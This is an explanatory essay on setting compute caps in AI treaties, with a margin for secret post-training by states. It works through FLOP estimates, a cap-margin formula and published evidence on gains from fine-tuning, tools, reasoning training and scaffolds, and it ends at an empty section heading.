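# Setting AI treaty compute caps with a margin for hidden post-training

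## Why a cap on training compute leaves room for hidden improvement

A compute cap is a treaty limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. No such treaty is in force, though researchers have published drafts, and any government that took the idea seriously would soon have to choose a number. The cap may have to be some way below the amount of computation at which models become dangerous, because a model can keep improving after the first and usually largest stage of its training, and a state could make those improvements in secret. The ratio between the dangerous amount and the cap is called the safety margin.

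### How developers train a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input text to produce an output. Training adjusts the parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a huge and varied body of text through the model in batches, and an algorithm changes the parameters after each batch to reduce the model's errors, usually in predicting the next token (a word or part of one). For example, an adjustment might make the model slightly more likely to follow "the capital of France is" with "Paris". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

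The result is a base model, which contains a lot of information in a rather inconvenient form. If given an exam question, it may well continue with another exam question, because that is what tends to come next in its training documents.

Any training after this point is post-training. One kind is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general-purpose model that a developer trains further on a large collection of radiological images. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that pretraining and fine-tuning rely on the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. So a team with the skill and chips to pretrain a model can also fine-tune one.

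The other main kind is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied a well-documented case. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how its researchers took an existing base model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. For each problem the system produced 16 answers. A simple program then checked each one, by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution, say, or by running a piece of code against tests. Nobody supplied worked reasoning for the model to copy. The algorithm scored each answer against the others in its group, by the formula

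advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and that a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring a second reward for correct formatting). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make answers like the right ones more probable. As training continued, the model's answers grew longer and came to include checks and alternative approaches. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so no answer has an advantage and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce on that problem. RL of this type therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, which is one reason to think that a limit on pretraining would also constrain the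 later stages.

Finally, what a model can do also depends on how much computation it uses when someone runs it. A reasoning system is a model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses more computation on each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark, lives high up until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said a sugar cube, while a reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a web browser, or write better prompts for it. Elicitation is the general name for bringing out what a model can do, whether by post-training, prompting, tools or more computation at the time of use.

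### Counting the computation

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

For language models there is a convenient rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

*Estimation*, the documentation for the research group Epoch AI's database of models, explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If developers run through the same data more than once, every repetition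 counts again.

DeepSeek-V3, the model family from which the RL experiment above started, makes a good worked example because its developer published the inputs. DeepSeek-AI (2024), in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning that each token passes through only a few of its many component networks, and only the parameters in use enter the count. So:

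6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using the total number of parameters by mistake would make the answer about 18 times too large, so it matters which count a claim about a model's "size" refers to.

An estimate based on chip-hours gives a similar answer. DeepSeek-AI reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip with slower links between chips. The H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of peak speed. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 3 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. This check is rough because DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP in *An International Agreement to Prevent the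 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That is about three times the 10^24 FLOP cap that they and MIRI propose.

Using a finished model requires only the forward pass, which for DeepSeek-V3 takes 2 × 37 billion, or about 74 billion, FLOP per token. An answer ten times as long takes about ten times as much compute. A cap on training compute does not limit this compute, because it is not used for training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the thresholds in European, American and British AI policy and found that none imposes any obligation based on the compute used when a model is run.

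Sources disagree on whether a count of training compute should include post-training. A recital of the European Union's AI Act favours including it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only pretraining, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes re-measuring it each time impractical, and partly because post-training used too little compute to change the total much. They accept that post-training can raise capability significantly, and suggest that regulators account for this indirectly when setting the threshold, which in effect means building in a margin.

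### Why the drafts limit compute and not capability

Treaties that cap training compute limit FLOP, although their drafters are mainly worried about what a model can do. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to restrict training according to the resulting system's capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. Testing the model afterwards does not solve the problem, because by then the model exists. MIRI's technical governance team adds that it may be impossible to contain a dangerous model once someone has created it.

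The compute for a training run can be known before the run begins. The calculation for DeepSeek-V3 needed only two numbers, both of which a developer chooses before training. An inspector could therefore refuse permission for a run that has not started. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out chips, can verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. They also point out that, with a given method of training, a developer cannot cut compute without losing capability, but may be able to get under a limit on test scores while leaving capability more or less intact. Compute also depends on physical equipment from a few suppliers. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, using machines that come exclusively from the Dutch company ASML.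 Governments can monitor such a supply chain far more easily than software.

Compute is therefore practical to limit, but it is not an accurate measure of danger. The link between the two rests on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between pretraining compute and a model's loss (its average prediction error). Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Because these correlations are imperfect, they call compute a very crude proxy for risk and conclude that a threshold should serve as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer examination. As MIRI observes, scaling laws also assume fixed training methods and data quality, and both are now improving.

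A treaty cap relies much more heavily on training compute as a proxy than a filter does. If a filter catches a harmless model, the examination that follows can correct the error. Under a cap, exceeding the threshold is itself the violation, so the threshold has to be right from the start. Yet nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to produce any particular dangerous capability, as MIRI's team emphasizes even while proposing specific numbers.

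### From a permitted model to a prohibited one

The difficulty appeared first in discussions of domestic law. Pistillo and Villalobos imagine a developer who owns a Model A, which lies below a legal threshold, and who wants something more capable. Training a new Model B from scratch would cross the threshold and bring regulatory duties with it. Further training of Model A might yield much of the same improvement without crossing anything. In their setting this is a loophole, and a legislature can try to close it by changing what counts. In a treaty the same manoeuvre is harder to deal with, because the party performing it may be a state that conceals the work. The sequence would run as follows:

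1. A developer trains a model with slightly less compute than the cap allows. Inspectors find no violation, and there is none.
2. A state obtains the model's parameters.
3. A hidden project within that state trains the model further, at a small fraction of the original cost.
4. The improved model has a capability that the drafters expected only from models above the cap.

The state may have little difficulty obtaining the parameters. The developer may be a company in its territory or part of its government. The model may be open-weight, like DeepSeek-V3, so that anyone can download its parameters and train them further. The state could also steal them. Copying parameters uses no training compute, and at one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. By then, the most expensive part of the work, which is also the easiest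 to monitor under a treaty, has been done openly and with permission.

The secret part is small by comparison, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). It therefore needs fewer chips, or the same chips for less time, which makes it easier to hide. Stricter accounting would not help much, because adding 1% to the total for DeepSeek-V3 raises it only from 3.29 to 3.32 × 10^24 FLOP. No one would notice that increase, however much the model's abilities had changed. A treaty could also forbid the further training or set a separate limit for it, but such a rule protects the other parties only so far as they can detect a breach, and this section concerns training that they do not detect.

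Hidden post-training can make a permitted model more dangerous even if it only brings out abilities that were latent in the base model. If a base model can help design a weapon only after further training, the other parties face the same danger whether that training created the ability or uncovered it. Post-training may also add more capability than it once did. Pistillo and Villalobos report a general view that fine-tuning usually modulates a model's general capabilities without significantly increasing them. If that held for every kind of post-training, a hidden project could do little to extend what a permitted model can do. But the view concerns fine-tuning as researchers knew it at the beginning of 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability improvements have since come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

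A base model therefore has a range of possible capability levels rather than a single one. The amount of pretraining influences where that range lies, but does not determine where in it a given team will end up. Any claim that models become dangerous at a certain number of FLOP thus depends on an assumption about what happens after pretraining. The danger point here means the pretraining compute at which a model with ordinary post-training first reaches a capability that the treaty is meant to prevent, though a hidden project has no reason to stop at ordinary post-training.

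Suppose the danger point is 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 9 × 10^25. If secret post-training improves a model as much as doubling its pretraining compute would, a model trained at the cap becomes equivalent to one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, well past the danger point. With a cap of 10^25, the same work would produce the equivalent of only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still below the danger point. But the lower cap also forbids every harmless and useful model between 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so drafters cannot simply choose the lowest number proposed. They need to know how much a capable, well-funded state could secretly improve the best permitted model, because that determines how far below the danger point the cap must be.

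## How to calculate a safety margin

A treaty states its cap in FLOP, but researchers usually report the effect of post-training as a change in test scores, such as a gain of eight percentage points on a set of mathematics problems. Drafters have to convert scores into compute before they can allow for hidden post-training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a unit for this, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to improve a model as much as a given technique does.

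### Measuring a gain in compute

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C, divided between parameters and data in the most efficient way, and measure its performance p without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same C, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
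4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

So if a fine-tuned model does as well as a plain model that took five times as much pretraining, the gain is 5.

Step 3 is the hardest, because answering it directly would require training a series of larger models. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments. If a small model with the technique beats a plain model trained with k times its compute, the gain must be more than k. In other cases, they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. For example, one method of checking a model's answers to mathematics problems added 8 points to its score, while about 200 times as much pretraining compute added 20 points. The method is therefore worth 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute. This estimate depends on the assumption of a straight line, which in this case was fitted to only two points.

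### From a gain to a cap

Now take a permitted model trained with C FLOP. Let G be the worst-case gain, meaning the compute-equivalent gain that a capable, well-funded hidden project could obtain beyond ordinary post-training. The project's finished model then performs like one that had C × G FLOP of pretraining and ordinary post-training. Algorithms also improve while a cap is in force, so the same number of FLOP buys a better model each year. Let A be the total gain from better algorithms over the cap's life. By the end of that period, the hidden project's model is equivalent to one with C × G × A FLOP at the time when the drafters estimated the danger point. This product has to stay below the danger point, which gives

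cap = danger point / (G × A)

and a safety margin of G × A.

Dividing a limit by a gain has precedents. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that American and European regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer builds a model by reusing an existing one. They also suggest allowing for a roughly hundredfold saving in training compute if the developer is willing to use 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute to run the model. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies keep a "safety buffer" by applying protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one that worries them, in case somebody later finds a way to enhance the model. The treaty formula expresses this kind of buffer in FLOP.

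Suppose the danger point is 10^27 FLOP, G is 10 and A is 9, which corresponds to two years of the threefold annual progress that MIRI cites. Then

cap = 10^27 / (10 × 9) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

or about 10^25. To check this, start from a model at the cap. Two years of better algorithms make it equivalent to 10^26 FLOP, and the hidden project's tenfold gain takes it to 10^27, exactly at the danger point. The cap thus has no slack if any of the three numbers is wrong.

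G must leave out the gains from ordinary post-training, because the danger point already includes them. Suppose worst-case elicitation is worth a factor of 100 over a bare base model, and ordinary post-training accounts for a factor of 10 of that. G is then 10 (if gains multiply, which I will question below), and drafters who used 100 would set the cap ten times too low. This double counting is easy to do with published gains, because many of them are measured against a bare base model. One of the largest in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, a factor of more than 3,900, is for training a model to follow instructions. Developers already did this routinely in 2023, so hardly any of that factor belongs in G.

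A can also overlap with G. An estimate of algorithmic progress that compares finished models from different years will include improvements in post-training, because finished models have already been post-trained. If G describes the best post-training that will exist at the end of the period the cap covers, A should cover only improvements in pretraining.

### Allowing for uncertainty

Nobody knows any of these inputs exactly, and the danger point is the least certain, so it is better to give each input a range. The figures below are illustrative and leave out A for simplicity.

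Because the uncertainty is a matter of factors, it is easiest to work with logarithms, where the division becomes a subtraction:

log10(cap) = log10(danger point) − log10(G).

Suppose log10 of the danger point follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 1, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the danger point lies between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP. Suppose log10 of G is also normal, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so G probably lies between about 3 and 30. If the two are independent, the first minus the second is also normal, with a mean of 27 − 1 = 26 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12.

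The central estimates alone give a cap of 10^26 FLOP, which has a 50% chance of being too high. To reduce that chance to 5%, drafters must set the cap 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, at an exponent of 26 − 1.645 × 1.118 ≈ 24.16, or about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. For a 1% chance, they must set it 2.326 standard deviations below the mean, at about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 1% cap is about 4,000 times lower than the central estimate of the danger point. The hidden project's expected gain accounts for a factor of 10 of this difference, and uncertainty accounts for a factor of 400.

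These percentages are the chance of a dangerous model if a state carries out the worst-case project. With only ordinary post-training, a model at the 5% cap would have about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. How much risk to accept is a political choice that also depends on the value of the models a lower cap would rule out.

The same arithmetic indicates which research would do most to relax the cap:

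| What drafters know | Combined spread | Cap at 5% chance (FLOP) | Cap at 1% chance (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 1.12 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| G is exactly 10 | 1.00 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^23 |
| Spread of the danger point is 0.5 | 0.71 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 |

Knowing G exactly would raise the 1% cap only about twofold, while halving the spread of the danger point would raise it about ninefold. This is because the squares of the spreads add, and the danger point contributes 1 to the total of 1.25 while G contributes only 0.25. G still matters, because every cap in the table would fall tenfold if research showed that its central value was 100 rather than 10.

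Treating the danger point and G as independent is convenient but may well be wrong. If an ability responds unusually well to reinforcement learning (RL), its danger point could be low, because ordinary post-training already includes some RL, and its G could be high. If the logarithms of the two quantities have a correlation of −0.5, the combined spread grows to 1.32 and the 1% cap falls to about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the earlier figure.

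### Where the formula fails

The gain from a technique depends heavily on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimate that teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine helped as much on factual and mathematical questions as increasing its pretraining compute more than 20-fold, but didn't help with translation. Treaty drafters therefore need the gain on each ability they fear, since an average over many tests would be of little use. They should then take the lowest of the resulting caps, which may not come from the ability with the lowest danger point. Leaving A out again, suppose that help with weapon design appears at 10^27 FLOP with a G of 10, and skilled hacking appears at 3 × 10^27 FLOP with a G of 100. Dividing by G gives a cap of 10^26 FLOP for weapon design and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for hacking, so the treaty needs the hacking cap.

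Drafters cannot find G by multiplying the gains from separate techniques. Gains of 10, 5 and 4 times would multiply to 200, but the true combined gain will be lower if the techniques correct many of the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish in this way when several techniques serve the same task, but they found too few studies of combined gains to test this. Measuring all the techniques together would be better.

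G may also change with model size, but the evidence is mixed. Prompting a model to reason step by step usually helps larger models more. But *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters pretrained on the same data, and the larger one gained no more from RL on a mathematics benchmark. Adding mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining data raised its gain substantially. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that RL helped most when pretraining had included a few hard problems, and less once pretraining had covered them thoroughly. Both papers measure gains in test scores, which do not translate directly into values of G. However, their results suggest that a state could prepare a permitted model for secret training by choosing its pretraining data, which a limit on FLOP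 would not prevent.

If G varies with model size, the right value is the one that holds at the cap. Suppose the danger point is 10^27 FLOP, and G is 3 for models of 10^24 FLOP but 10 for models of 10^26 and above. Drafters who tested only the small models would set the cap at 3.3 × 10^26. A hidden project could then make a model of that size equivalent to one trained with 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, well past the danger point.

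In some cases G has no finite value. A plain language model cannot browse the web no matter how much pretraining it gets, so for a task that requires browsing there is no C′ to estimate. G can also become very large when more pretraining barely improves a score. Using the straight-line method, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark for one combination of fine-tuning and repeated answering, and they warn that some of these estimates look implausibly high. The problem partly disappears if ordinary post-training already includes tools, because both models in the comparison then have them. Where it remains, drafters would have to skip the conversion and test directly for the smallest model that can reach the dangerous ability under worst-case elicitation.

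### The dispute over pretraining compute as a proxy

The formula also assumes that pretraining compute still has a fairly stable relationship with capability, which many researchers doubt. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a clear lack of consensus on whether compute thresholds are desirable. Sara Hooker, a prominent critic quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Ansari goes further and says training compute does not determine capability at the frontier, though he still considers thresholds a useful pre-screen. Even *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a global pause, defends compute only as a pragmatic, indirect proxy that regulators should recalibrate with capability tests.

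The critics' best evidence comes from reasoning training, the RL that teaches models to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that probably started from it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and using the same amount for more pretraining would have made little difference. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less total training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold.

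Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because the smaller model's compute count excludes the compute used to train the stronger model. Caputo (2025) concludes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that if progress moves away from larger pretraining runs, legal rules that rely on those runs will lose their effectiveness just as the new methods add to the risk.

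These objections are serious for a fixed threshold but weaker against a cap with a margin. If reasoning training can replace nine-tenths of the pretraining, that is an estimated tenfold gain, and drafters can divide by ten when they set the cap (unless their estimate for ordinary post-training already includes it). The formula would fail if the gain had no upper limit, because enough post-training could then bring any base model to any level of capability, and no cap on pretraining would offer protection. The reply to the critics is that pretraining still limits what later training can achieve. Epoch AI itself accepts that reasoning training relies on a strong base model.

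The most direct evidence for this reply comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of reasoning and trained them with RL on chess puzzles, varying the compute for each stage. A model's loss after pretraining strongly predicted its success after RL, and the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value as RL continued. Models with more pretraining data also improved faster under RL, while weakly pretrained models gained little. For the 20-million-parameter models, there was enough data to estimate how well they would perform with unlimited RL, and pretraining loss predicted that too.

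In the same experiments, however, RL sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had previously given a probability of less than 5% on hard puzzles, so a base model's usual outputs are a poor guide to what it can do after RL. The experiments were also small. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters trained on up to 200 billion tokens, but by the rule of thumb for training compute, that is at most about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of MIRI's proposed cap.

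Evidence from full-sized models partly supports each side. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier but only 32% of the variation across all models. The data end before developers had scaled up reasoning training very far, so the frontier figure may have fallen since.

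For a treaty, variation below the frontier matters more, because permitted models would be there. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. If that variation is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, its spread is about 0.6, slightly more than the illustrative spread for G, and a model at the 90th percentile gets about six times as much from its compute as a typical one. A hidden project would start from the best permitted model it could find, so drafters would need to reduce a danger point estimated from typical models before dividing it by anything else.

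## Measured gains from fine-tuning, tools and reasoning training

The margin formula requires measured values for hidden gains. Davidson and colleagues, who proposed the compute-equivalent gain, also estimated it for fourteen published techniques. Their estimates are a good place to start because they show how much the gain depends on the choice of test. They are mainly of historical interest, though, because they date from 2023, before reasoning models existed.

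### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five types. Tool enhancements teach a model to use something outside itself, such as a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the input, for example by adding a few solved problems. Scaffolding is a program around the model that splits a task into steps, stores notes and passes messages between copies of the model. Solution choice means generating many answers and picking one. Data enhancements provide better examples for fine-tuning.

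Most of the techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in pretraining compute would have, and some by more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Some techniques shifted compute from training to use. For example, one team had a model write 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and trained another copy of it to pick the best. This improved scores by more than a 26-fold increase in pretraining compute would have, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute.

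Many of these figures are lower bounds, because the enhanced model did better than the larger plain model it was compared with. But the figures could also be too high, because Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest gain when a paper allowed several comparisons on the same benchmark, and researchers tend to publish results on tests that suit their technique.

A weak baseline can also inflate a gain. Prompting Google's PaLM models to reason step by step seemed to be worth about 9 times the compute on several tests. But the largest PaLM model had too little training for its size, which made extra scale look less useful than it really was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a family of models that had probably been through more suitable training, they found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven benchmarks. (On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one,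 so the method gave a meaningless answer.)

### Toolformer, Orca and InstructGPT

Toolformer is a language model with between 6 and 7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Its base model took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The fine-tuning ran through 2,000 batches of 128 sequences, each up to 1,024 tokens long, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives

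6 × (6 × 10^9) × (2,000 × 128 × 1,024) ≈ 9 × 10^18 FLOP,

which is less than 0.1% of the original compute. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, a model that took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Dividing 3.1 × 10^23 by 1.5 × 10^22 gives the 20-fold gain. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a model with 7 times its compute, and on translation it hardly improved, even though it had a translator. The calculator does much of the work in the arithmetic test, so the figure is a poor guide to tasks for which no such tool exists.

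Learning from a teacher model gave a smaller gain on a much wider range of tasks. Researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a large, varied set of questions with detailed explanations, then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model, Orca, to imitate the answers. This took about 2.5% of Orca's original training compute, and Orca then roughly matched ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues assumed it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and took the geometric midpoint, about 10, as the gain.

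This technique cannot improve the strongest model in existence, because it needs a stronger one as the teacher. That restriction would matter less under a treaty, since developers have already trained many models with more compute than the proposed caps. A hidden project could train a permitted model on answers it had collected earlier from those models.

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 human demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model that predicted which answers people would prefer. The two stages together took about 0.3% of the pretraining compute. When human judges compared answers, the first stage improved them more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and the second more than a further 130-fold increase. Multiplying 30 by 130 gives the combined gain of 3,900.

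Nobody compared models that far apart, since the largest GPT-3 in the test was only about 130 times the size of the smallest. The training had also optimised for exactly what was measured, the judges' preferences. The smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3 on three tests of truthfulness and summarising, which implies a gain of more than 130. On many standard language tests, the training didn't help at all.

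The same training has a gain of 1 on one test, 130 on another and 3,900 on a third. If the danger point is 10^27 FLOP, using these numbers as G (the worst-case gain beyond ordinary post-training) would put the cap at 10^27, 8 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The survey cannot provide a single margin because none of its compute estimates is for weapon design or hacking.

### Reasoning training

The most important new technique since the survey is reasoning training. Epoch AI estimated its gain by fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models as a function of pretraining compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided this by the compute of the model without reasoning training. For o1, with GPT-4o as the baseline, the ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

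Epoch AI repeated the exercise with two mathematics tests and other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its estimates of the gain ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. All depend on guesses about which model each reasoning model started from. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet also included other improvements, for example, the method wrongly credits those to reasoning. Epoch AI also warns that its curves leave out progress in pretraining methods, which could make the gain look too small.

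About half of the gain comes from letting the model write more before it answers. Epoch AI could separate this effect from that of training because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, which increases its output 10 to 20 times. Training and extended thinking contributed roughly equally. Since gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3 for each. Even without extended thinking, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so longer answers may account for more than half. According to Epoch AI's summary, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL helps mainly by enabling models to use longer outputs productively. A hidden project with enough chips to run the model for longer would get the whole gain, so drafters should not count only the part due to training.

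Longer answers can replace only a limited amount of training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked at how many tokens the best models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while those with the full amount needed 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although the paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. Scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every release period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

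Reasoning training also takes much more compute than the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey. According to Epoch AI, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until about September 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or nearly 20% of the compute for pretraining DeepSeek-V3, because the model had to generate some 2 trillion tokens. To get this gain, a hidden project would need far more chips than if it used the usual share of less than 1% of pretraining compute.

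Reasoning training produced essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, but raised scores on most of the others by more than 5 percentage points. It helped a lot in mathematics and very little in creative writing or in guessing where someone took a photograph. One likely reason is that developers can most easily train models on tasks whose answers a program can check. If so, G is probably larger for hacking, where a program can check whether an attack worked, than for designing a biological weapon, where a check requires a laboratory. Most benchmarks also consist of easily checked tasks, so they may exaggerate how much reasoning training helps on other tasks.

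### Models that act as agents

Many of the abilities that worry treaty drafters involve long sequences of actions, so tests of agents (models that pursue a task through repeated actions with tools) may be more relevant than exam questions. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests how well AI models act on their own, ran the base model and released versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, cybersecurity, machine learning and question answering. All used the same simple scaffold. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version on 30%.

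METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work by rewriting the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and training a reward model to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

METR did not convert these results into compute, but a rough conversion is possible. OpenAI's post-training added about 26 percentage points before rounding, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about 10 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the post-training was worth roughly a 10-fold increase in training compute. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, METR's extra 8 points were worth a factor of 10^(8/26), or about 2.

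The factor of 10 is the effect of ordinary post-training, which the danger point already includes. The factor of 2 is much closer to what G represents, because METR started from a model that had already received ordinary post-training. But it is probably too low for a state, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, left many obvious techniques untried and expected that substantial further gains were possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning model six months later.

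Reasoning training initially improved exam scores more than agent performance. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found R1 only marginally better than DeepSeek-V3 at autonomous tasks. R1 did slightly better than o1-preview, while METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) had found V3 level with the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison between R1 and V3 misses part of the gain from reasoning training because, as Epoch AI points out, DeepSeek had already trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model.

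A hidden project could also build a better scaffold, which requires no training compute. METR (2026) tested whether the scaffolds that AI companies have optimised for their own models outperform its general-purpose ones. It compared time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with a simple loop of actions in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data, which is no better than chance. GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

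Other researchers have found that scaffolds differ greatly, mainly in running cost. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two recent models in three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks. In the best cases, switching from a general scaffold to one designed for the benchmark achieved the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, though on one benchmark the switch helped some models and harmed others. Drafters cannot use these ratios of running costs as values of G, but lower running costs would let a hidden project get more work out of a few chips.

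### Scores at a fixed amount of pretraining

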